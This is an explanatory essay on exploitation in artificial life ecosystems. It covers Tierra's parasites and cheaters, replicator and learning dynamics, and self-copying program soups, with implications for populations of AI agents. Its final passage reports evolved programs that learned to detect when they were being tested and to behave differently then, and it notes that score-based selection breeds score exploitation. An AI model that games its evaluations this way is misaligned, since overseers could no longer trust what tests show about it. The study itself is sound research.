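# Exploitation in artificial life ecosystems and what it implies for populations of AI agents

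## Evolving programs, learning agents and the meaning of exploitation

An artificial life ecosystem is a simulated world in which many programs or agents copy themselves, vary, and affect one another's success. Researchers build these worlds mostly to watch evolution faster and with more control than living populations usually allow. The work that led to the best-known platforms began in 1989. According to Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Steen Rasmussen at Los Alamos created an environment for self-replicating programs that year, using the language of a computer game in which programs compete for a machine's memory. The programs overwrote their neighbours while trying to copy themselves, and the populations soon died out. Thomas Ray's Tierra fixed this problem a year later, and Avida, which a group at Caltech began in 1993, became the most widely used platform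 of this kind.

Exploitation appeared early in these worlds and has kept recurring. Here it means any case in which one agent gains from another's resources, code, signals or cooperation without giving an equal return. Sometimes the experimenter built it in, but in Tierra it evolved without anyone designing it.

### Worlds without a score

Much of evolutionary computing works toward a goal that someone has written down. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare it to horse breeding. An engineer who wants a walking robot uses a "fitness function" to score each candidate controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, and breeds from the high scorers. Open-ended digital evolution has no such goal, and a program succeeds only by getting copied. Programs compete for processor cycles to copy their code and for storage to hold the copies.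 Some last long enough to reproduce and others disappear.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a recent world of this type, in which the organisms are small language models. Each model outputs a string of text that serves as its genome. When run as a program, the string trains a new model to output the string in turn. The surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, runs every genome under the same rules, without inspecting it or deciding what its offspring will be. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, an outside program copies and mutates the candidate solutions, such as bus schedules, which cannot copy themselves.

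The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Avida gives programs extra processor time for carrying out logical operations. The experimenter doesn't pick which programs succeed, but does choose which operations earn a reward. Adami warns of a related habit among modellers, who adjust a world's parameters until it produces patterns they find interesting, so that "you often 'get what you select for'".

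### Variation, heredity and selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes. The principles do not specify how traits are inherited, so traits passed on by imitation or teaching also qualify. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster.

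How well a type does depends on its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. A mutant strand and the original both doubled at the same rate, once a minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original strands grows more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes.

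Evolution stops if any one of the three conditions is missing. A language model that copies its own weight file makes perfect copies, so it can multiply but, as Hintze notes, cannot evolve. Models that write out their genome by sampling make mistakes. Most mistakes in Hintze's runs broke the program, but in one lineage the word "ever" became "evs." in a comment, which the computer never executes, and all 20 children of that mutant carried the error.

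A trait can also spread because the copying process is biased toward it, regardless of whether it helps agents succeed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) controls for this with a neutral condition in which agents' prompts still mutate and pass to successors, but incentives no longer determine whose prompt is passed on. Any changes in that condition are therefore not due to selection.

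### Parasites, partners, cheaters and mimics

Ecologists classify relations between two types by how each affects the other's growth. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) defines mutualism as increasing the growth of both, competition as reducing the growth of both, and parasitism as increasing the growth of one and reducing that of the other. A flower and its pollinator are mutualists. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes parasitism in Avida, where a parasite program lives inside a host program and runs on processor cycles taken from it. A host can reproduce by itself, a parasite relies on the host's code or resources, and a hyperparasite lives off parasites.

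Cheating is narrower, since it requires cooperation to exploit. When iron is short, many bacteria release molecules called siderophores, which gather iron that any nearby cell can absorb. A cell that absorbs this iron without making siderophores is a cheater. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* treats cheating as a special form of parasitism, in which the parasite uses a social trait as cooperators do but does not contribute to it. Biologists disagree about how readily cheating arises. Many models of trade between species assume that giving always lowers the giver's fitness, which makes cheating always possible. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* drops that assumption and counts a change as cheating only if it raises the actor above average fitness and pushes the partner below it. No such change existed in many of its simulated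 cases, which suggests that whether cheating is possible can depend on the terms of the exchange.

A mimic gains by displaying another type's signal without having the quality it indicates. For example, a harmless hoverfly has wasp-like stripes that keep birds away. An arms race is repeated adaptation and counter-adaptation between opponents. In Avida, a parasite can infect a host only if they share at least one logical operation that both perform. Hosts that share none with the current parasites spread, and then parasites that can infect those hosts spread too. Such a race may escalate, or the opponents may repeatedly return to earlier adaptations.

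### Selection on a population, learning by an individual

Selection changes a population by changing which members it contains. Suppose half the programs on a machine share memory and half grab it, and the sharers run out of room and vanish. The remaining programs all grab memory, although none of them has changed its code. A program learns if it tries both policies itself and settles on grabbing. Selection and learning are easy to confuse in language models because training looks so much like evolution. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classes the training run of a single model as the development of an individual, and holds that selection acts on finished models and their lineages, which people copy, modify, deploy or abandon.

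Evolution and learning differ in speed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a population whose members inherit fixed behaviour with one whose members learn and pass on what they have learned. Selection alone can only spread a behaviour that some member already has, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best type starts out rare. When learning is inherited, the speed of adaptation no longer depends on how common the best type is at the start. The Baldwin effect is an intermediate case. Offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, but the ability to learn still helps evolution because individuals that can pick up a useful behaviour survive to reproduce.

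For all that, a population under selection and an individual that learns can follow the same mathematics. Write $x_i$ for the share of the population using strategy $i$, $f_i$ for that strategy's payoff, and $\bar{f}$ for the average payoff in the population. The replicator equation is

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

A strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average and shrinks if it trails. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the standard example, a contest between hawks, who fight, and doves, who give way. The prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 4. Two hawks get −1 each on average, a hawk takes 2 from a dove and leaves it nothing, and two doves get 1 each. From those payoffs the equation gives:

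| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Average | Rate of change in hawks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.072 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.10 | −0.62 | −0.072 |

If we treat one unit of time as a single step, which is crude, hawks go from 10 to 17.2 per cent of the population. They do well while rare because nearly everyone they meet gives way, and badly once common because they mostly meet each other. This is frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's payoff changes with how common it is. The population settles at half hawks, where everyone earns 0.5, compared with 1 in a population of only doves.

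In some games, the mix of strategies never settles. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategies' shares of the population cycle endlessly around an even mixture, with each strategy growing as the one it beats declines. The average payoff stays at exactly zero throughout, so a log of the average alone would not show these changes.

### Why imitators and learners follow the same equation

Nothing in the equation requires birth or death. Suppose each agent looks at one other agent, picked at random, between rounds. If the other earned more, the agent copies its action with a probability proportional to the difference. A dove is as likely to look at a hawk as a hawk is to look at a dove, so the net flow depends only on which of the two is likelier to switch. Under the proportional rule that comes to a constant times the difference in payoffs, and the hawks' share changes by

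$$k\,x(1-x)(f_{\text{hawk}}-f_{\text{dove}})$$

This is $k$ times the replicator equation. With payoffs between −1 and 2, $k$ can be at most one third. At that maximum, with 10 per cent hawks, the expected change is 0.024 per round, in the same direction as before and a third as fast.

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996; journal version 1998) derived the proportional rule from what an individual would want. Individuals in the model remember only the last round and see one other agent's action and payoff. They want a rule that never lowers their expected payoff, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. Under every such rule, individuals change their action only by copying the one they saw, and the proportional rule is the best of these rules. When everyone in a large population follows it, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation approximates the population's behaviour in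 the short run.

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) gives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. A single agent holds a probability for each action. After playing an action and receiving a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1, it moves that action's probability toward 1 by a fraction $\alpha u$ of the remaining distance and scales the others down so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The expected change in an action's probability $p_i$ is $\alpha\,p_i(u_i-\bar{u})$, where $u_i$ is the action's expected payoff and $\bar{u}$ is the agent's own average payoff. In the hawk-dove example, the 0.1 that was the share of hawks in the population becomes each agent's probability of playing hawk. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the expected change in that probability is $0.024\alpha$. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*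 (2014) gives other learning schemes that lead to the same equation.

So exploitation can spread through a population without anyone dying or reproducing. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models such a case with 512 users who run AI assistants and tend to copy the choices of more successful peers. A losing set-up goes extinct when its last user switches to another.

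### Where the match breaks down

The reinforcement result holds in the limit as the learning steps shrink toward zero, and the match covers any fixed stretch of time but not the indefinite future. Börgers and Sarin also found that when their conditions fail, learners show "probability matching", a tendency to play each action about as often as it succeeds. Real learners take steps of some size and estimate payoffs from small samples. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) follows two such learners in the hawk–dove game, in one run with batches of only five plays. If the two start out alike, the equation predicts that both will settle on the same mixture of hawk and dove and stay there. But that balance is unstable for two separate learners, so noise can tip one toward always playing hawk and the other toward always playing dove. If agents keep exploring by trying actions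 at random at a steady rate, the equation gains a term that works like mutation and pulls them toward using all actions equally, as Garrido-Merchán shows.

Small changes in how agents imitate can reverse the outcome. For example, copying anyone who did better is not equivalent to the proportional rule. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.3, while a risky one yields 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky action is better on average, at 0.4 against 0.3. But a risky player who looks at a safe one sees a higher payoff 60 per cent of the time, while a safe player who looks at a risky one sees a higher payoff only 40 per cent of the time. Schlag proved that in cases like this, everyone in a very large population of such imitators ends up choosing the worse action.

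The equation also assumes that types differ only in how they fare in the game. Tarnita and Traulsen show that dropping this assumption can change the outcome. In one of their examples, an exploiting type gains from its victims, harms them, and drives them extinct when both types would grow equally fast alone. If the victims' own growth rate is raised by half and the interaction stays the same, the two types coexist. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), most of the results that tie learning to the equation are similarly restricted to one-shot games, in which actions set payoffs but leave the environment unchanged. Such games do not describe parasites that use up their hosts.

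The equation also can't introduce new strategies, because a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. It can describe how a parasite spreads once one exists, but the first parasite has to come from mutation, an agent's own search, or the experimenter.

### Four questions for every case

Each world's interaction rules determine what an agent can read, run, change or take. Hintze's organisms cannot read one another's directories, so none of them can live by stealing a neighbour's trained model, even if that would benefit them. Ray stopped Tierra's programs from writing into each other's memory but let them execute each other's code, and parasites arose by doing so.

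A program or agent may inherit code, a prompt, weights or a habit picked up by watching others. What it inherits determines how faithfully an exploit is copied and whether anything an agent learned is passed on with it.

What agents exploit depends on who or what decides what is copied. If a breeder selects agents by a score, the breeder will produce agents that exploit the score. If survival in the world decides, agents can also exploit the other inhabitants. With imitation, the agents themselves choose what to copy.

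Whether exploitation was built in or arose on its own is often a matter of degree. Researchers implemented the Avida parasites that Fortuna and colleagues describe, and what evolved was the contest over which parasites could infect which hosts. Avida's predators are a mixed case, because the instruction for attacking a neighbour is part of the world's language but a program has to acquire it by mutation. In Tierra, the only pressure was toward fast copying and nobody designed the parasites, but Ray had written the rule that let one program run another's code. Researchers can test how much a result depends on such a rule by changing the rule and running the world again. If the parasites disappear, and nothing outside the simulation works by that rule, they were an artifact of the simulation.

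## Tierra: parasites that no one designed

Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, built Tierra to watch evolution inside a computer. According to *Life, but not as we know it* (Highfield, 1993), he placed a single self-copying program of 80 instructions in an otherwise empty memory on 3 January 1990. He had written the program to debug the simulator, and he expected to spend perhaps years tinkering before anything interesting happened. Lehman and colleagues, Ray among them, report that Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs could not copy themselves and reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Other programs then appeared that exploited these parasites.

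### The rules of the world

Ray called the memory the soup. In the experiments described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), it holds 60,000 instructions, and every program in it has its own simulated processor. Each processor has a pointer to its next instruction and a few registers, which hold addresses and numbers. Ray simulated the whole machine partly for safety, since self-copying programs that mutate on real hardware could be hard to eradicate. He also wanted to be able to move the system to new computers as old ones became obsolete. A third reason was that real machine code is brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks it.

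To make the language less brittle, Ray limited it to 32 instructions and removed numerical addresses. Ordinary machine code sends the processor to a numbered location, so a mutation in the number sends it somewhere useless. Ray replaced this with addressing by template, an idea borrowed from biology, where one molecule finds another because their surfaces fit together. Two of Tierra's instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed and serve only as markers. A jump instruction followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest stretch of code that reads 1110, the complementary pattern. The search runs outward from the jump to a limit that Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions, and it can extend beyond the program that started it.

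A program may write only in its own block of memory and in one other block, which it requests for its daughter. It may read and execute any other program's code. In his 1992 working paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray compares this boundary to a "semi-permeable membrane". The ban on writing elsewhere prevented the mutual destruction that had killed off Rasmussen's populations. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) describes the ban as robustness that the designer hard-wired into the world, so the programs never had to evolve protection against overwriting.

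A scheduler called the slicer gives each program a turn on the real processor. Ray could give every program the same number of instructions per turn, which favours small programs because they need fewer instructions to copy themselves. He could also make the turn proportional to the program's length, which favours neither large nor small programs. A second routine, the reaper, starts killing programs when the soup is about 80 per cent full. Newborn programs join the bottom of its queue, and it kills from the top. A program that makes an error, such as searching for a template and failing to find it, can move up a place. The dead program's code stays in memory until something overwrites it.

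Tierra mutates programs mainly by flipping random bits, roughly one in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding two where they should add one.

The first program, which Ray called the ancestor, finds the markers at its two ends and subtracts one address from the other to get its own length. It requests a block of that length, calls its copy procedure to fill the block, and then splits off the daughter with a new processor. Its parts lie in this order:

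| Instructions | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Marker 1111, the beginning |
| 4–22 | Code that measures the program |
| 23–38 | Reproduction loop: request memory, call the copy procedure, divide, repeat |
| 39 | Spacer |
| 40–43 | Marker 1100, the start of the copy procedure |
| 44–74 | Copy procedure |
| 75–78 | Marker 1110, the end |
| 79 | Spacer |

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it measures itself only once. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 copies and their unfinished daughters fill the soup, and the reaper starts killing programs.

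### One flipped bit

The copy procedure's marker, 1100, differs from the end marker, 1110, only in the third digit. That digit is instruction 42, and a mutation in the instruction's lowest bit changes the 0 to a 1, which makes the two markers identical.

A program born with this mutation finds its own beginning as usual, then searches forward for 1110 and finds the pattern at instructions 40 to 43, well short of its real end. It adds one for the spacer that should follow, calculates its length as 45, requests a block that long and calls the copy procedure. The call searches for 1100, but the mutation has removed the program's only 1100, so the search continues into the neighbouring code. If a normal program lies within the search limit, the mutant's processor jumps to that program's copy procedure and runs it there. The procedure copies whatever the processor's registers point to, and they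 still hold the mutant's address and the length 45. A return instruction then sends the processor back to the mutant, which releases a daughter made of instructions 0 to 44.

The daughter has no copy procedure, but it carries the altered marker, so it also measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces daughters like itself. Ray named it 0045aaa, after its length and its place in the order of discovery. It cannot reproduce alone in the soup, but it reproduces faster than its host when it is beside a normal program, because it is shorter and the copying loop takes ten steps for each instruction copied. According to the code Ray published, producing a later copy of the parasite takes 463 executed instructions, compared with 813 for the ancestor.

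By a rough calculation, this mutation should arise easily, about once every three to five million instructions executed. The ancestor has 400 bits, and at Ray's copying error rates, a newborn has this particular bit wrong once in 5,000 to 12,500 births, or once in every 4 to 10 million instructions. Random flips in the soup also hit this bit in one of the 375 residents about once every 8 million instructions. The combined rate fits Ray's observation that parasites typically begin to emerge within the first few million instructions, which took under an hour on the laptop he used for development. His collection of saved programs also suggests that the mutation arises easily, since it contains 191 different programs of length 45 but only 7 of length 44 and 7 of length 46.

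Ray described the relationship as commensal, meaning that one party gains while the other is unaffected. The parasite runs the host's code without interrupting the host's processor. But the two compete for memory, and the parasite's shorter genome gives it the advantage, so hosts decline as parasites spread.

### Immunity, captured processors and cheats

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated for long periods. Parasites kept appearing among them but failed to spread. Ray tested one of these 79-instruction programs by placing the parasite 0045aaa between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and soon died out. When he repeated the experiment with the ancestor as host, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely.

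A parasite of 51 instructions eventually overcame the immunity. It descended in a single step from 0045aaa, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing instruction 39. Ray also tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against the immune host, and all failed, so the extra length alone did not explain the success. At first he concluded only that the parasite had evidently evolved some way around the immunity. *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) explains that parasites can overcome immunity by measuring themselves again before each replication. This suggests that an immune host's code leaves the parasite's processor with the wrong address or length, and that measuring again corrects it.

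Other hosts evolved into hyperparasites. The one Ray dissected has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When a parasite's processor enters the hyperparasite's copy procedure, it makes one copy of the parasite. An ordinary host's procedure would then return the processor to the parasite, but this one jumps to the hyperparasite's reproduction loop. The hyperparasite's code also measures the hyperparasite again after each reproduction, which overwrites the address and length in the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

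*Ecological Evolution* (Ray, 1996) names two resources that programs exploit in one another: processor time and the information in their code. A parasite that runs a host's copy procedure leaves it intact for the host to use, whereas a hyperparasite takes processor time that the parasite can then no longer use to copy itself. Hyperparasites can also reproduce without parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

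That left a population of close relatives, and programs evolved in it that could reproduce only in groups. Ray's example has 61 instructions. After each reproduction, its processor has to return to the program's beginning to measure it again, but the program searches for a template that lies at the end of its genome. The processor can get back only if a similar program sits immediately before this one in memory. The search then finds the template at the end of that neighbour, and the processor jumps there, runs off the neighbour's end and enters the beginning of the program it started from.

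The apparent benefit is a smaller genome. These programs are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three markers instead of four. Three markers allow only eight patterns, and sharing templates with a neighbour helps a program work with so few. Ray called these programs social. In a population of near-identical relatives, they run little risk of having the wrong neighbour.

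A cheater of 27 instructions exploited this arrangement by occupying the space between two social programs. When a processor ran off the end of the first, it entered the cheater instead of the second. The cheater loaded its own address and length into the registers, then passed the processor to the second program at a point past the code that would have measured that program. The processor then used the second program's copying code to copy the cheater.

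The sequence from the first parasite to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions, but not every run followed it. In his 1994 account, Ray says that hosts evolve immunity "in some runs" and that hyperparasitism evolves "sometimes".

### What parasites did to the population

To study these relationships without further evolution, Ray set the mutation rate to zero. He also had to require every program to produce exact copies of itself, because parasites copy code unreliably and scramble genomes even when the system flips no bits. Ray did not know how this happened, but he suspected that parasites could not distinguish live code from dead or half-copied code.

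With evolution switched off, hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles. Parasites multiply while hosts are plentiful. As hosts become scarce, more parasites find no copy procedure within reach, and each failed search counts as an error that moves them up the reaper's queue. When enough parasites have died, the hosts recover. Ray identified these as Lotka–Volterra cycles, after the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. The search limit makes parasites' success frequency-dependent, because a parasite needs a host within a few hundred instructions to reproduce.

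He also matched hosts of different lengths against each other without parasites. Hosts of lengths 79 and 80 settled into a small repeating cycle, and neither eliminated the other. At length 82, the contest became chaotic after about 4 million instructions, but still neither side gained an advantage. A program of 93 instructions died out against the 79 after about 6 million. A program of 89 instructions lasted less than 1 million, because its code needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to make a copy.

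To test the parasite's effect on diversity, Ray put hosts of twenty different lengths into one soup. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. He then repeated the run with the parasite 0045aaa added, and fifteen host lengths and the parasite remained after the same number of instructions. Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence keeps a community diverse. The comparison rests on one run with the parasite and one without, and he did not offer a mechanism. Since the runs had no mutation, the parasite can only have preserved existing lengths, not helped to create new ones.

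### How much Ray built in

Ray wrote that these interactions "are not programmed into the system, but emerge spontaneously". In 1992 he told the University of Delaware's Messenger that, apart from the ancestor, he had predefined only the physics and chemistry of the programs' universe, by which he meant the architecture of the computer. But that covers a great deal, because his chapter says that the operating system and the instruction set "determine the topology of possible interactions between individuals", and gives parasites and hosts as an example.

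In Highfield's article, the Oxford ecologist Robert May found the work stimulating but had "slight reservations" about how far the conclusions were "perhaps inadvertently built into the program" and about how robust the findings were. Ray replied, "I am not clever enough to have 'built in' such a rich ecology". He also denied designing the ancestor so that its mutations would lead to these communities.

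The reply denies deliberate design, but May had said "inadvertently". Ray could write rules that made parasites likely without foreseeing them. He let programs execute each other's code, and he let a search that failed in a program's own code continue into its neighbours' code. Under those two rules, any program that loses its copy procedure but keeps the call to it becomes a parasite if a host is near enough. The two markers were also so similar that a one-bit change to the ancestor could produce a working parasite.

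The strong pressure toward parasitism in Ray's best-known results came partly from his scheduler settings. He had explored the ecology in detail only in runs that favoured small programs. If every program gets an equal turn, the parasite copies itself about 1.76 times as often as the ancestor, because it needs 463 instructions where the ancestor needs 813. If turns are proportional to length, the parasite gets 45/80 of the ancestor's processor time, and the ratio falls to 0.99. The parasite then loses its speed advantage and still depends on having a host nearby, though its smaller demand for memory may help.

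Ray's case is stronger for the later stages. The rules don't specify a host that captures a parasite's processor, and the example he found took 19 changes to the ancestor's code. A relationship that the rules permit also does not necessarily evolve. Ray split the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they reproduced and formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved in Tierra.

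The names for these relationships are also partly Ray's choice. He acknowledged that he saw familiar ecology in his soups because he was trained as an ecologist, and that biologists with other training would probably see something else. But the mechanisms do not depend on the labels, since one can trace the parasite's processor into its neighbour's code and back whatever the two programs are called.

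One late adaptation exploited the scheduler directly. After a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray examined a program whose genome was 36 instructions long but which requested 72 instructions' worth of memory for each daughter. In that run, the scheduler allocated turns in proportion to the memory a program occupied, not the amount of working code, so the empty half doubled the program's processor time. Handling the inflated length took three extra steps in each round of the copying loop, but the additional processor time outweighed them. The program gained a larger share of a common resource without taking any neighbour's code.

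### What happened when the rules changed

Cosmos, a Tierra-like system from the University of Edinburgh, is close to a version of Tierra in which programs cannot execute each other's code. Taylor and Hallam explain in *Replaying the Tape* that programs in Cosmos cannot read each other's code directly, although they can send messages to their surroundings and receive them. In the reported experiments, communication did not evolve, and the programs generally had fewer ecological interactions than Tierra's parasites. This supports the view that parasitism in Tierra depended on access to other programs' code. But Cosmos also has a two-dimensional grid and makes programs collect energy to stay alive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of code access.

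Cosmos is also relevant to May's question about robustness. Taylor and Hallam ran it 19 times, changing only the random seed. The general behaviour was the same in all runs, but small differences accumulated into significantly different outcomes. They recommend at least nine runs to check whether a result holds despite such chance differences. Ray's diversity test used far fewer. Highfield reported in June 1993 that researchers at Oxford had independently verified Ray's work in the preceding weeks, which is some reassurance that the main results were not peculiar to one machine. In another paper, *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*, Taylor and Hallam advise caution in using results from such systems to build general theories of evolution.

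Ray also varied several other rules, including the mutation rate. In runs that favoured small programs, the programs shrank fastest when a mutation struck about one in four individuals per generation. At higher rates the populations often died out. Programs of only 22 instructions evolved within hours and copied themselves in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. But the most kinds of parasite and host persisted at lower rates, of one mutation per eight or sixteen individuals.

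He also compared four versions of the instruction set, which differed in how they moved information among the registers. According to Ray's 1994 account, populations changed gradually under two of them and in bursts under the other two, where they evolved further. Diversity sometimes dropped sharply without any outside disturbance, often when parasites found a way past the hosts' immunity and displaced much of the population. The successful type's descendants then diversified until diversity returned to its earlier level. These comparisons show that the course of evolution depends heavily on the instruction set, but Ray does not report in that account whether all four versions produced the same parasites and hyperparasites.

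In long runs where Ray made processor time proportional to program length, programs with lengths in the eighties dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. In one run that favoured large programs outright, genomes grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Ray acknowledged that he did not know which features of Tierra were essential for evolution to work, because he had succeeded on his first attempt.

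### Why the novelty ran out

Ray hoped that exploitation would keep evolution going. He argued that because each new parasite or defence changes the environment of every other program, it could drive self-reinforcing growth in complexity and diversity. But Standish notes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and Avida both produced a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out.

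Standish measured this in a run of 6 billion instructions, with processor time proportional to length so that large programs faced no penalty. He tested the evolved programs against each other in pairs and treated two of them as the same type if they interacted with the others in the same way. That reduced the run to 26 types. He then estimated how much of each type's genome its behaviour actually depends on. If there are $M$ different programs of length $\ell$ that all behave alike, the complexity in instructions is

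$$C = \ell - \log_{32} M$$

because each position can hold any of 32 instructions. An 80-instruction program with $32^{20}$ equivalents has a complexity of 60, since twenty instructions' worth of its code makes no difference to what it does.

Genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion instructions executed, but complexity did not grow with them. The ancestor scored about 70 for complexity, and none of the types that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions scored above 44. A type of length 45 appeared after 2 million instructions, so changing the scheduler had not prevented programs of the parasite's length. Seventeen of the 26 types had appeared by 402 million instructions, and the next did not appear until 2.4 billion. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* likewise reports that most of the diversity arises in the earliest stage of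 a run. Standish cautions that the run was not especially long by Tierra's standards and that complexity might need more time to grow.

Adjusting the scheduler did not solve the problem. Standish reports in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* that under full pressure for short genomes, evolution reduces the ancestor to extremely simple programs. Without that pressure, programs get longer but not more complex. Even under strong pressure, evolution does not always reach the shortest solution. In Ray's repeated runs, genomes in some populations reached 22 instructions, but in others they stopped shrinking at 27 or 30, and running those populations longer made no difference.

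A common explanation is that Tierra's environment is too simple. It consists of uniform memory and processor time, and once programs have adapted to these and to each other, they have little left to adapt to. Avida's designers responded by rewarding programs for solving computational problems. Ray tried to give his programs a more varied environment by spreading Tierra across a network of real computers, whose owners would donate spare processing time. He hoped for a digital counterpart to the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animal life more than 500 million years ago. Standish describes the outcome as mixed. Ray's team started with programs made of several cooperating processes. Under mutation, these programs did not revert to a single process, but they did not grow more complex either.

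## Replicator soups: why parasites keep appearing and when hosts survive

Ray wrote Tierra's first host by hand, and changing one bit of it was enough to produce a parasite. Parasites might therefore depend on a host that someone designed. Several other experiments begin with random numbers or random code, so a host has to arise by itself before anything can live off it.

### Barricelli's numbers

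Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments with artificial organisms in 1953, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The organisms consisted of whole numbers in a row of 512 cells, which was all that the computer's 5 kilobytes of memory allowed. In each generation, a number copies itself as many cells to the right as its value, or to the left if it is negative, so a 5 in cell 10 appears in cell 15 in the next generation. If cell 15 currently holds a −3, the 5 also copies itself three cells to the left of where it started, into cell 7. A number on its own only moves, and it needs other numbers nearby to multiply. When different numbers land in the same cell, a collision rule either leaves the cell empty or writes a new number computed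 from them, which serves as a mutation.

In Barricelli's system, numbers formed groups that reproduced as a unit. He also reported parasites, groups that could reproduce only when a host group was present. Some hosts survived their parasites and others died. Nobody had designed the hosts. The evidence is thin, however, and Ashford and colleagues note that Barricelli lacked the resources to verify such properties rigorously. They rebuilt the system, extended it to two dimensions and again saw self-propagating patterns. But they measured total numbers of cells and copying attempts and did not track stable groups, so the case for parasites still rests on Barricelli's own reports.

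Barricelli's larger runs, which lasted up to 5,000 generations, usually ended with one simple organism filling the row and repeating itself. He claimed to have avoided this by applying different collision rules in different areas or by swapping segments between worlds running in parallel.

### Self-copying programs from random bytes

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google, 2024) showed in much more detail how self-copying can begin without an ancestor. The team filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each string as a program. Their language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two heads along the string, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and loop.

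In each epoch, the system picks random pairs of programs. It joins each pair end to end and runs the 128-byte string from the left, reading at most 8,192 characters. Program and data share the same bytes, so the code can rewrite itself and its partner. The system then cuts the string in half and returns the halves to the soup. It never adds or removes a program, and it rewards nothing. A program can spread only by writing its own bytes over another program.

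To detect this, the team used high-order entropy, which they define as the entropy per byte minus the compressed size of the soup per byte. The entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and do not compress, so the result is about 0. If the soup held only copies of one 64-byte string with no repeated bytes, the entropy would be 6 bits per byte, but the soup would compress to almost nothing, so the result would be close to 6. A sudden rise therefore indicates that some program has taken over.

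A replicator took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common with random mutation switched off. Luck in the starting bytes doesn't explain them either, because a replicator present at the start could spread within 128 epochs, and only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover that early. Even a hand-written replicator planted in the soup took over within 128 epochs only 22 per cent of the time. A lone replicator is fragile because the code on the left can destroy it whenever it is on the right of a pair.

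Other replicators often emerge after the first successful one. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, a replicator appeared at epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup and probably interrupted the replicator's copying, because a zero byte ends a loop. A new family of replicators that tolerated zeros eventually took over.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) studied this succession in 32-byte programs written in the machine code of a real processor, the Z80. Each program had a polynomial to compute. A correct answer raised its chance of interacting with another program from 0.3 to as much as 1, but the program still had to copy itself. The earliest common replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying code and displaced the programs that could solve their tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell.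 It recovered when replicators that needed only a few bytes for copying took over, because they had room left for the computation.

The experimenters also lowered a successful program's chance of interacting if it took many steps to compute its answer. Programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they evolved to distinguish the test from the interaction. These programs halted early only when a particular register was non-zero. That register held a non-zero input in fifteen tests out of sixteen but always held zero during interactions.

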